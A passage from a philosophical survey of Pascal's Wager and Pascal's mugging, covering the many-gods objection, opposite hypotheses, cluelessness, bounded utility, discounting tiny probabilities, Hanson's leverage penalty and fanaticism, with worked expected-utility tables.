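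Finally, a person might assign the threat no credence at all, not even zero. This seems the most honest response to a question that reason cannot settle, but it leaves the expected utility undefined for any act that the threat might affect, including refusing to comply. The person still has to act, so they need to choose in some other way, such as by dominance, or find evidence that makes one hypothesis more credible than its rivals.

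## Do rival and opposite hypotheses cancel the threat?

Pascal's table includes only one god. According to the *many-gods objection*, other possible gods attach infinite rewards or punishments to other acts, so the table needs more columns. People often make the stronger claim that a sensible person may ignore any such threat, because one can imagine an equal threat against complying with it. That claim depends on how probable the two threats are, which people who make it seldom discuss.

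### From Diderot's imam to a god for every number

Denis Diderot, the editor of the French *Encyclopédie*, objected in 1746 that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." In 1982 the philosopher J. L. Mackie wrote that the church that saves people might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunnis, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile had already shown in 1966 that the objection does not need gods with real followers, past or present. He suggested considering, for each real number *x*, a god who would rather contemplate *x* than do anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that alternative gods of this kind are plentiful.

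In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Pasternack (2012) collects other philosophers' examples of gods who reward only those who prefer Chardonnay to every other wine, gods who require people to step on every third crack in the pavement, and gods who punish people in proportion to the number of insects they have killed. He adds his own example of a god who demands that people wear purple slippers indoors.

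Diderot's version weakens the Wager less than it seems to. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, considers one possible god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected utility, so the Wager cannot choose between them, but unbelief still has only finite expected utility. An unbeliever might add a generous god who saves everyone. That gives unbelief infinite expected utility too, but a Christian is now saved by two of the possible gods and an unbeliever by only one, so Pascal's defender can still call unbelief the riskier bet. To make the risks equal, the unbeliever needs to add a god who saves only unbelievers.

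### Gods who punish the wager

Such a god is an *opposite hypothesis*. It has the same stakes as the original but punishes exactly what the original rewards. Duncan notes that Leslie Stephen used the idea against Pascal in 1898, and that David Hume had earlier suggested that a god who took offence at human folly would spare only the philosophical sceptics.

Martin's Perverse Master, who torments believers and rewards unbelievers, is the harshest of these figures. The friendliest is Richard Carrier's god, who wants honest inquirers in heaven. Carrier thinks honest inquiry leads to doubt, so this god admits only nontheists. A critic objected that this is not the heaven of the Bible. In *The End of Pascal's Wager*, Carrier (2006) replied that she had missed the logic of the Wager, which starts from our not knowing whose assumptions are correct.

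With a sceptic-favouring god added, Duncan's table becomes symmetrical.

| | A god who saves only Christians | A god who saves only Muslims | A god who saves only unbelievers | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| No religion | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Every row now has infinite expected utility, however unlikely the third god is. The unbeliever only has to admit that this god might exist, and does not have to believe in it, which would be self-defeating.

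Martin draws the stronger conclusion that the infinite rewards and punishments cancel, so the finite values decide the matter, and these favour unbelief. But ∞ − ∞ is undefined, not zero. The subtraction is defined if we replace ∞ with the surreal number ω. Let p1 be the credence in God and p2 the credence in the Perverse Master. The infinite part of the expected utility is then (p1 − p2)ω for belief in God and (p2 − p1)ω for unbelief. These terms are zero only if p1 = p2, and Martin gives no argument that God and the Perverse Master are equally likely.

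Adding more gods does not help. Martin next introduces an Anti-Perverse Master, who rewards belief in himself or in the Perverse Master. The infinite parts of all four rows cancel only if God and the Perverse Master are equally likely and the Anti-Perverse Master is exactly twice as likely as either. Evidence for those proportions is hard to imagine.

Martin accepts that the believer can respond with a further god, but he argues that the unbeliever can always add another, so everything cancels in the long run. That does not follow either, because a total that alternates forever between 1 and 0 never settles at 0. He makes a better, more modest point that the winner is whoever can refuse to give the other side's latest god any credence.

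### Equality, cancellation and lack of guidance

People who use opposite hypotheses tend to conflate three claims: that a threat and its opposite are equally probable, that they cancel, and that they leave us with no guidance. If they cancel, together they make no difference to the choice, which then depends on ordinary advantages and disadvantages. That is incompatible with having no guidance, because if complying would leave the person worse off in ordinary terms, the person should refuse.

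Suppose someone has a credence of 2 in a million in a threat and 1 in a million in its opposite. Either would do a billion units of harm, and complying would do 50.

| | The threat is real (2 in a million) | The opposite is real (1 in a million) | Neither is real | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −50 | −1,000,000,050 | −50 | −1,050 |
| Refuse | −1,000,000,000 | 0 | 0 | −2,000 |

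Compliance wins by 950. Pointing out that an opposite exists has halved the advantage of complying, roughly, and has not removed it.

In general, if *p* is the credence in the threat, *q* the credence in its opposite, *H* the harm and *c* the cost of complying, compliance wins when (*p* − *q*)*H* > *c*, or equivalently when

*p* − *q* > *c*/*H*

Here *c*/*H* is 50 divided by a billion, or 5 in 100 million. Refusal wins only if the threat's credence exceeds its opposite's by less than that. The opposite has a credence of 100 in 100 million, so the threat's would have to be below 105 in 100 million. It is 200 in 100 million, so refusal loses. Duncan derives the same condition for religion, with the value of heaven in place of the harm and the worldly sacrifices of belief in place of the 50.

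Equal credences are neither necessary nor sufficient for cancellation. Suppose the original threat is a loss of 1 billion units, with a credence of 2 in a million, and complying uses up 50 units. If the opposite hypothesis threatened 2 billion units at half the credence, the expected losses would be equal at 2,000 units each, and refusing would be better by the 50 units it saves. If both hypotheses instead had a credence of 1 in a million and the opposite threatened only 500 million units, complying would be better by 450 units.

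An unrelated rival makes no difference in this example. The Chardonnay god punishes or spares people according to their taste in wine, whether or not they comply with the threat, so he adds the same amount to both rows. With finite stakes, most invented gods are therefore irrelevant, because only gods who care about the act in question can affect the choice.

The picture changes as the harm grows. With the cost of complying still at 50, the room for error shrinks:

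| Harm | Refusing wins if the threat's credence exceeds its opposite's by less than |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 5 in 100 million |
| 1 trillion | 5 in 100 billion |
| ω | 50/ω, an infinitesimal |
| ∞ | no comparison is possible |

In the last row, complying and refusing both have an expected utility of −∞, even though the threat is twice as likely as its opposite. The harms have not cancelled. If they had, refusing would be the better choice because it saves 50 units, but that saving no longer affects the result. The tie shows only that the arithmetic does not rule out refusing an infinite threat. Almost any extra source of infinite harm, including the Chardonnay god, would produce the same tie.

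If ω replaces ∞, complying is better by one millionth of ω minus 50, so the person has to judge which hypothesis is more likely.

### Are some gods more likely than others?

Schlesinger's tie-breaking rule likewise favours the act most likely to win the infinite prize. A recent popular essay, *Pascal's Wager Is A Good Argument*, applies this rule to religions. In its example, someone with a credence of 10% in Christianity, 5% in Hinduism and 1% in Islam should wager on Christianity if each religion requires belief to escape hell.

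The rule ranks acts, so a person has to add up the chances of reward from every god who would accept a given act, including gods they consider unlikely. Suppose they have 10% credence in the likeliest god and 4% in each of three others, who would all accept a simple life of prayer that the first god rejects. The simple life has a 12% chance of success, so it is a better bet than pleasing the likeliest god.

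*Common objections to Pascal's wager* argues that those who think God is exactly as likely to reward unbelief as belief need evidence for that symmetry, and it questions what such evidence could be. It cites two considerations in favor of a god who shuns believers: God seems hidden, and we can proportion belief to evidence. It also cites two against: we can calculate expected utilities, and there is long historical testimony to gods who want belief. The paper tentatively suggests that the considerations against such a god are stronger. Philosophers have tried several ways of making that comparison more precise.

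The philosopher Jeff Jordan's appeal to tradition is the best known. He argues that generations of inquirers have examined the established religions, whereas nobody has examined the gods that philosophers make up. He considers these gods so implausible that we may ignore them, just as we ignore the chance that a tossed coin will land on its edge. In *Pascal's wager revisited* he proposes giving a credence of zero to any theology that has nothing in its favour beyond logical possibility. He says a woman can reasonably be certain that she had parents, although it is logically possible that she did not. He admits that such certainty leaves her open to losing bets, but thinks that only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it.

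The coin is a doubtful model. We ignore the chance that it lands on its edge because hardly anything depends on it. Someone who would lose a billion units if it did would be wise to ask how often that happens. Pasternack attacks the appeal to tradition itself. Past thinkers may have been our intellectual peers, with abilities as good as ours, but not our epistemic peers, because they lacked our knowledge. Newton was perhaps no cleverer than Aquinas, but he knew about inertia, which undermines Aquinas's argument that motion requires a first mover. Traditions also held for centuries that demons spread disease.

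Pasternack's criticism shows that tradition is weak evidence, but weak evidence may be enough to keep the opposite hypothesis from cancelling the threat. In the worked example, the person only has to think the traditional threat more likely than its opposite by more than 5 in 100 million. Religions that contradict one another have all survived for centuries, so survival can't be a reliable sign of truth, but it would be surprising if it carried no information at all.

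Another way to rank gods is by simplicity. William Lycan and Schlesinger point out that when several theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. They argue that the idea of an absolutely perfect being is simple because it implies all of God's other traditional attributes, whereas the idea of a god who likes a certain number leaves many questions open. This argument may well count against Cargile's gods, but it is much weaker against an opposite hypothesis, which changes only who gets the reward. Perfection implies perfect knowledge, but it does not obviously imply a policy of saving believers and excluding honest doubters.

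Others limit the wager's audience. James Franklin holds that Pascal was writing for men of the world in Paris in 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin complains that philosophers indulge in "what-ifs" about gods with strange motives, whereas safety engineers at nuclear power plants cannot indulge in such speculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka replies that Pascal's contemporaries knew of Judaism, Islam, Greek and Roman paganism, the religions of the New World, several kinds of Protestantism and alleged Satanism, and could easily have imagined more. Franklin's comparison is also of limited help, because engineers know enough about pipes and valves to set aside far-fetched failures, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what gods punish.

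*Pascal's wager revisited* describes a related notion, the *live hypothesis*, meaning one that a person could adopt without revising most of their other beliefs. Theism is a live hypothesis for many people, but Druidism is not. Jordan treats having to revise those beliefs as a drawback, which is a reasonable basis for choosing between options that are otherwise about equal. But the drawback is finite, so it cannot outweigh a real difference in the chance of an infinite harm. Duncan adds that if someone has any evidence for a hypothesis, they cannot give it zero credence merely because it isn't live for them.

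Pasternack prefers to exclude gods by using the structure of the decision table. A trickster such as the Norse god Loki might reward one follower and deny the next on a whim, so his column has no fixed value. This removes Loki from the table but leaves the Perverse Master, who rewards and punishes as consistently as Pascal's God.

### Evidence on the other side

Duncan accepts that probabilities matter, so he gives up what he calls the ambitious many-gods objection, which holds that any positive credence in a god who favours sceptics defeats the Wager. His more modest objection takes into account that the New Testament supports a god who saves Christians, while no scripture supports a god who saves sceptics. He considers this scriptural evidence extremely weak, but recognises that even a slight advantage for the Christian god would defeat the unbeliever's case unless something balances it.

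He judges the balance of probabilities on moral grounds. A perfect god would not shut people out of heaven for innocent beliefs, so he gives each of the exclusive gods a probability of at most a small fraction of 1%. He compares such a god to a teacher who hands out Halloween sweets to every child except one with red hair. No child had earned the sweets, but leaving one out is still unfair. A god who favours sceptics is also unfair, but less so, because that god rewards the intellectual virtue of respecting the evidence, which Pascal assumes is insufficient to show that God exists.

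So scripture favours one god and morality the other, within a range far below 1%. Duncan denies that any human can weigh such different considerations finely enough to say that one god is, for example, 0.001% more likely. He concludes that the Wager gives no guidance. His argument is more defensible than Martin's because he does not claim that the credences are equal or that the gods cancel.

This argument relies on the god being good, so the moral evidence disappears if the threat comes from a being that nobody supposes to be good. Duncan considers imperfect gods and replies that the scriptural evidence disappears too, since Christians do not worship a morally flawed god. That reply works for demons who happen to favour Christians, but it would not work for a threat backed by some independent evidence.

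### Bartha's competition among gods

Pascal wants people to act in ways that will make them believe, so if someone takes the wager while still in doubt, their credences will change and they will face the wager again with new ones. Bartha asks where this process ends. He adapts models of evolution in which populations compete, replacing the populations with wagers.

*Infinity in Pascal's Wager* sets out the rule, in which salvation has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0. After each round, a person multiplies their credence in each god by the expected utility of wagering on that god, then divides the result by the credence-weighted average expected utility of all the wagers. Suppose the two candidates are a jealous god, who rewards only his own followers, and a very nice god, who rewards everybody.

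| | The jealous god exists | The very nice god exists |
|---|---|---|
| Wager on the jealous god | 1 | 1 |
| Wager on the very nice god | 0 | 1 |

If a person starts with a credence of 1/2 in each god, wagering on the jealous god has an expected utility of 1 and wagering on the nice god has an expected utility of 1/2, for an average of 3/4. The credence in the jealous god rises to 1/2 ÷ 3/4 = 2/3, and over the next two rounds to 6/7 and 42/43. Bartha requires a person's credences to be a stable end point of this process, which here means a credence of 1 in the jealous god.

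A perverse god who never rewards his own followers does even worse. Wagering on him has an expected utility of zero, so credence in him falls to zero after one round. To reach Pascal's conclusion in larger tables, Bartha also requires that the end point still hold when any new god is added. He argues that, under this requirement, one should give all one's credence to jealous gods, including Pascal's.

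This may describe how someone's beliefs change if they keep taking the wager, but it gives them little reason to believe. The nice god's generosity makes it unnecessary to bet on him, but it doesn't make him less likely to exist. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* lists the general worry that utilities alone may never be an adequate reason to revise a credence. For threats the result is perverse, since credence moves towards whichever power makes the most exclusive demands. The rule also doesn't dispose of the opposite hypothesis. It eliminates the perverse god only by scoring him on how he treats his own followers, though the danger was in how he treats the followers of other gods.

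### Indifference and its limits

If evidence cannot show whether a threat or its opposite is more likely, perhaps we should treat them as equally likely. The *principle of indifference* holds that someone with no more reason to believe one of several competing claims than another should give each the same credence. If you know only that a coin is about to be tossed, a credence of one half in heads seems right and 0.9 seems arbitrary.

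But the credences that indifference gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone about to take a book from a shelf, where each book has a cover of a single colour. If the options are "red" and "not red", indifference gives red a credence of one half. If they are red, blue, yellow and so on, it gives red a much smaller one. The same is true of threats. If the options are "this power punishes refusal" and "it does not", the threat gets one half. If they are a power that punishes refusal, one that punishes compliance and one that does not care, the threat gets a third. No single division seems to be the natural one.

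Many philosophers have therefore given up the principle of indifference. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because doctors and scientists use this kind of reasoning whenever they start an analysis with an uninformative prior, a starting credence that favours no result. She thinks the unrestricted principle is false, but that we can still recognise cases where indifference is right.

One such case concerns the distant effects of small acts. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays many other people, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive. This could result in an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but leaving her at the kerb could do the same in an exactly parallel and equally plausible way. One should have equal credence in both possibilities, so their contributions to expected value cancel out. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and regards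 it as harmless.

She claims that the expected effects cancel, not the actual ones. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will typically be about 100 units from zero. The expected total is still zero, because a gain of any given size is as likely as a loss of the same size.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when a person has some reasons to think that one act will have better remote effects, different reasons to think that the other will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people and serious arguments that it has too few, but the two sets are not symmetrical. It would therefore be a mistake to give each side a probability of one half just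 because the debate is unresolved. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

Duncan's two gods are a complex case, with scripture on one side and morality on the other. Greaves tentatively suggests that a rational person in such a case may have a set of credences instead of a single one. In the worked example, suppose the credence in the opposite hypothesis stays at 1 in a million, but the evidence permits any credence in the threat from 0.5 to 2 in a million. Refusing does better by 550 at the bottom of that range, and complying does better by 950 at the top. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act does better on every credence in the set, so the person may do either. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no other act does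 better on any credence in the set, so neither act is permissible.

The liberal rule gives an unbeliever what Duncan wanted, permission to refuse without claiming that the credences are equal, and it gives the believer the same permission. The rule also has a drawback outside religion. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that a permissive rule of this sort is in tension with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources.

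### Mirror images and mere rivals

Greaves's example of the old lady suggests a test for whether symmetry can be used against a threat. One swaps "punish" and "spare" in the threatening hypothesis and asks whether anything one knows favours one version over the other. If a philosopher invents a god who tortures people for not whistling on Tuesdays, the swap produces a god who tortures them for whistling. No scripture, witness or theory favours either god, so equal credence is reasonable, and the slight nuisance of whistling every Tuesday is reason enough not to do it.

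A purely invented reverse wager fails in the same way. If some power might punish people for finding out about it, another might punish those who avoided finding out. With no evidence for either, the choice rests on the ordinary benefits of knowing things.

This kind of symmetry makes the two credences exactly equal without any estimating, because whatever is true of one hypothesis is true of its mirror image. Nobody could estimate two tiny credences closely enough to show that they differ by less than 5 in 100 million, let alone by only an infinitesimal. With exact equality, the threats cancel whether the harm is a billion or ω, leaving only the burden of complying. If the harm is ∞, even equal credences don't make the threats cancel, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

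The argument is unsupported once something breaks the symmetry, and the threat itself may do so. Suppose someone starts with equal credence in a power that punishes refusal and one that punishes compliance, and a stranger then demands compliance on pain of torment. If the first power is twice as likely as the second to send such a messenger, the credences are now two to one in its favor, as in the worked example. A power that punishes compliance might also send the messenger, perhaps to find out who gives in to bullies. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it requires a separate account of the power's motives, so symmetry can no longer justify the credence it is given.

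The same applies to an old religion with a scripture, or to any threat for which somebody has offered an argument. The evidence may be poor, and the evidence on the other side may be just as good. Someone who has looked at both and cannot rank them is in Duncan's position, and may reasonably say that the threat gives them no guidance. Merely observing that an opposite threat is conceivable does not establish this. If the harm is large enough, there will still be a case for complying when the threat is even slightly more probable than its opposite, unless it is a mistake to let so small a credence decide what one does.

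## Should a tiny chance of an enormous harm move us?

Infinite utilities caused most of the trouble with the arithmetic so far, but much of the argument remains without them. In *Pascal's mugging*, someone backs a demand with a promise or threat that is enormous but finite, and almost certainly false. The rule of maximising expected utility still seems to require the victim to pay.

### Two muggers

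Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, coined the term "Pascal's mugging" in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In the mathematician Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even a minute probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths gives a vast number of expected deaths. Yudkowsky says he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

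The philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) makes Pascal the victim and replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the man would bring back ten times the money. The mugger therefore offers 2,000 times the money, but Pascal refuses because so large a repayment is much less likely.

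The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) chance that the mugger has them, and a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, which he counts as one unit of utility.

| Happy days promised | Credence that they will come | Expected gain | Expected gain minus the wallet |
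|---|---|---|---|
| 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100 | 99 |

Pascal finds no flaw in the mugger's mathematics and hands over his wallet. When Pascal mentions his doubts about infinity, the mugger replies that his own powers are finite.

Pascal at first refuses an offer of 2,000 times his money because bigger promises are less credible. This is a good defence, but he gives it up when he states one credence for every promise, "however extravagantly generous", and lets the mugger pick the number afterwards. Unless that credence is zero, the mugger can then pick a number large enough to make the deal worth taking. The same would happen if the mugger threatened days of torment.

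Yudkowsky considers Bostrom's numbers too small to show the real difficulty. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he says he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. Bostrom's 1,000 quadrillion is 10¹⁸, so at those odds the offer would be worth less than the wallet.

### When a claim outgrows its improbability

Pascal could return to his first defence and give less credence to larger claims, but his credence would have to fall fast enough as the claims grow. If his credence in a threatened harm of *N* units is *p*, the expected harm is *p* × *N*. The table shows this product for three ways *p* might fall as *N* grows.

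| Harm threatened (*N*) | Expected harm if *p* = 1/√*N* | Expected harm if *p* = 1/*N* | Expected harm if *p* = 1/*N*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 | 1 millionth |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 | 1 trillionth |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

Threatening a larger number of people, *N*, helps a mugger only if credence in the threat falls more slowly than 1/*N*. It does under one standard formal version of Occam's razor, which halves a hypothesis's starting credence for every extra bit, or binary digit, needed to describe it fully. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits therefore starts at about one in a million. This penalty seems strict. Since 2³³² is roughly 10¹⁰⁰, a threat to 10¹⁰⁰ people would have negligible expected harm if it took much more than 332 bits to describe, and a threat involving a being with magical powers may well take that many.

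But suppose the mugger now threatens a googolplex of people, or 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. This adds only a few words to his threat, whereas the description would have to grow to more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits to keep the expected harm small. Short descriptions can specify enormous numbers, so the harm can grow far faster than this rule lowers the credence.

The problem arises even without a mugger. If a person considers every hypothesis about how their acts might affect such large numbers of people, stranger hypotheses add larger and larger amounts to the expected-utility sum. Yudkowsky points out that the sum then never converges, so no act has a definite expected utility. This is the same problem as Pascal's Revenge, but it arises even when every outcome is finite.

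### Is a threat evidence for itself?

Bostrom's mugger admits that his word is not conclusive but says it must count a little in his favour. He is right, and Bayes's rule for updating credences shows how much it counts. Hearing the speech multiplies the odds that he has the powers he claims by the *likelihood ratio*, the probability that he would say these words if he had the powers divided by the probability that he would say them if he didn't.

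Suppose one in a million strangers without the powers would make such a speech, and one in ten strangers with them would. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.1 divided by 0.000001, or 100,000, so hearing the speech raises a credence of 1 in 10²⁰ to about 1 in 10¹⁵. That is a large change, but the man is still almost certainly lying. Even if everyone with the powers made the speech, the ratio could not exceed a million, and it falls as false threats become more common. Naming a larger harm raises the ratio little or not at all, since a liar can name any number.

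The victim also needs to know whether the harm is more likely if they refuse than if they pay. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued that the two possibilities cancel out, and another answered that people keep their word more often than chance. A third objected that facts about people may not apply to the mugger if, as he claims, he is not a normal person, and that if his claim is false, he began with an outrageous lie for profit.

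The third reader gives good reason to distrust the mugger, but distrust does not make the threat and its opposite exactly equally likely. If the victim finds the threat even slightly more likely, a great enough harm favours paying. The threat therefore needs to be only very slight evidence that it is true. The mugger can choose a harm large enough to compensate, unless the victim's credence falls as the harm rises or the victim has some reason not to multiply credence by harm at all.

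### A limit on how bad things can get

One reason not to multiply without limit is that utility may have a limit. If no outcome is worse than a loss of 1 million units, the expected loss from refusing a threat is at most 1 million units times the probability that it is real. A victim asked for 5 units should therefore refuse whenever their credence in the threat is below 5 in a million. Once a threat reaches the limit, making it larger, or even infinite, gives the victim no more reason to comply.

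Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that there is a limit to how bad suffering can be, because additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. They also show that such a limit leads to strange choices even when no probability is small. Suppose the limit is a loss of 1,000,000 units, and a million years of torment already amounts to a loss of 999,999. A person faces that torment if a fair coin lands on heads and nothing if it lands on tails. They should agree to increase the torment to a trillion years in return for a treat worth 2 units on tails, since the extra years can add at most one unit to the loss. This example reverses one that Beckstead and Thomas give about very long happy lives.

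If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, it also makes decisions depend on places that nobody can affect. If enough good lives in remote galaxies brought the world close to its upper limit, greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would add almost no value. A limit on how bad things can be for one person avoids that result, but it doesn't solve the coin toss problem.

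Putting an upper limit on value can still favor some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a Utopia whose historians cannot rule out a small chance that a conspiracy has hidden a horrific past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit and further benefits hardly count. Utopia's planners might therefore choose a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real, over one that helps everyone if it isn't.

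### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Monton, who defended the Wager against the mixed-strategies objection, revived the idea in 2019 and called it *Nicolausian discounting*. Anyone who adopts it can dismiss the mugger without claiming to know he is lying.

Anyone who would ignore tiny chances first has to say how small is small enough. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, a blog essay, objects that people apply the label "Pascal's Wager" to risks of 1% or even 10%, and says that by this reasoning Russian roulette would be fine if the gun had more than ten chambers. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) suggests, as a first attempt, ignoring any event that a person should expect to happen less than once in their lifetime. But that rule would have most people ignore the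 risk of a fatal car crash, and they are right to wear seat belts.

The seat belt example also shows that the answer depends on how one groups risks. If the chance of a serious crash is one in a million per trip, a driver who ignores chances that small will never buckle up, yet over 50,000 trips the chance of at least one crash is about 5%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends seat belts as a way of reducing this overall risk. That is sensible, but a rule that ignores small probabilities needs a principle for deciding when to add risks together. Someone who receives threats throughout their life could add those together too.

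Ignoring improbable outcomes raises the same difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas consider a one-half chance of ten happy years. Those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. Someone who ignored each of them would judge the chance worthless. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude a state of the world can no longer distinguish a small risk from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome in that state from a much worse one.

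A more careful rule depends on how extreme an outcome is compared with the others an act might produce. Pruss (2022) suggests trimming, which replaces all values beyond some point with the value at that point if their total probability is tiny. Beckstead and Thomas discuss *tail discounting*, which uses the extreme outcomes only to break ties. Both rules can handle the example of the ten happy years. But tail discounting still has a sharp cutoff at the probability threshold, so creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating a single one with a probability just above it. And someone with a threshold of 0.00001 will still give up any sure gain for a 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize, which is hardly less reckless than doing so for a smaller chance.

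Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that there is a problem with any form of discounting, the policy of ignoring outcomes with small probabilities. In some lotteries every outcome has a small probability, and nobody should ignore them all. But any procedure for choosing which ones to keep either brings back the verdicts that discounting was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences.

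Another defence of rounding down appeals to the quality of the evidence. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as those of a lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. Rounding down is more persuasive for such credences, because nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether a mugger's threat deserves a credence of 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰. But a credence that we can't distinguish from zero may still not be zero, and if the harm is large enough, the difference between those two figures determines whether one should act on the threat.

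*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* (October 2025) compares candidate thresholds below which a probability may be ignored. One of them, from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, relies on *stochastic dominance* instead of a fixed number. By this test, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. People who use only this test and are already very unsure how well things will go overall are permitted, but not required, to ignore sufficiently small probabilities of extreme outcomes. The threshold then comes from their background uncertainty instead of from a convention.

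### Hanson's leverage penalty

The remaining proposals change the credence instead of the decision rule. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that claims of unusual influence over many people deserve low credence because such influence is rare. If *N* people's lives depend on one person's decision, only about one person in *N* can be the one who decides. Before looking at any evidence, a person's credence that they are the one who decides should therefore be about 1/*N*. Yudkowsky calls this a *leverage penalty*.

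The penalty belongs in the middle column of the earlier table, where naming a larger number does not help the mugger. His case depends on his evidence. Suppose a fiery gap opens in the sky at his command, and this is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is not. The credence in his claim rises from 1/*N* to about a billion divided by *N*, so the expected number of lives saved by paying is about a billion, whatever *N* is.

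Yudkowsky thinks this is the best proposal available but finds the state of mind it produces odd. After seeing the sky open, the victim pays but remains almost certain that the mugger is lying. If *N* is a googolplex, nothing a person could see in a lifetime would change that. In one of his examples, a physicist has to reject a simple theory that fits all the data because, if it were true, people alive today could affect a googolplex of future lives. Yudkowsky would prefer to say that such strong evidence should make people reconsider their starting credences. He adds that this applies only to evidence they have seen, not to evidence a mugger asks them to imagine.

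The penalty is also not quite strong enough on its own. At a credence of exactly 1/*N*, paying five dollars saves one life in expectation, which is an excellent bargain. Yudkowsky therefore combines this penalty with the penalty for complexity, though he still described the problem as "wide-open".

Hanson's reasoning also doesn't directly cover threats of punishment in hell, because it concerns influence over other people and hell threatens the person who is choosing. Bostrom's mugger likewise offers the days to Pascal himself. One could extend the penalty by treating days like people, since few days in a life of *N* days can be the day that settles all the others. That extension is much less secure, because every long life has a first day, and a person who has lived only a few decades knows that they are near the beginning.

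### Karnofsky's sceptical prior

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should not take expected-value estimates literally. An estimate is evidence about how much good or harm an act will do, and people should combine it with what they already know about similar acts.

A simple model shows the effect. Before hearing the claim, the person thinks the act's true value is probably near zero, with credences that follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1. They then hear an estimate of *X*, whose likely error is also a bell curve, with standard deviation *s*. Their best estimate becomes

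*X* / (1 + *s*²)

With a careful estimate, the error *s* is small and the answer is close to *X*. For a mugger's claim, the error could easily be as large as the claim, so *s* = *X* and the answer is *X*/(1 + *X*²). Above 1, larger claims therefore have less influence. A claim of 1 counts as 0.5, a claim of 10 as about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 as about 0.001.

This explains better than a threshold does why wild promises shouldn't move people. But the explanation depends mostly on the bell curve, which gives an effect more than ten standard deviations above the average a probability of less than 1 in 10²³. Extreme outcomes are often more likely than a bell curve implies. The largest wars and epidemics, for example, have killed thousands of times as many people as typical ones. With a prior that allows for such extremes, credence falls more slowly as the claimed effect grows, and large claims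 may again give people reason to act. The bell curve also gives infinite outcomes zero credence, so using it assumes an answer to Pascal's question.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* accepts an openly dogmatic solution, in which people are extremely confident that Pascal's mugger is lying or mistaken. The paper presents this as the most promising way to justify refusing him, but grants that it will not rule out every long shot.

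A mugger's argument need not involve magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it. The descendant can't dismiss this argument by disbelieving in wizards. Everyday acts might also make the future worse, so the descendant must again compare tiny credences.

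### Two chains of trades

Because every way of justifying a refusal to pay the mugger has drawbacks, some philosophers have considered paying, at least in principle. In decision theory, *fanaticism* is the view that, for any sure gain and any positive probability, however tiny, there is a finite gain so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the sure gain. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that the alternatives are worse, without assuming that people should maximise expected value.

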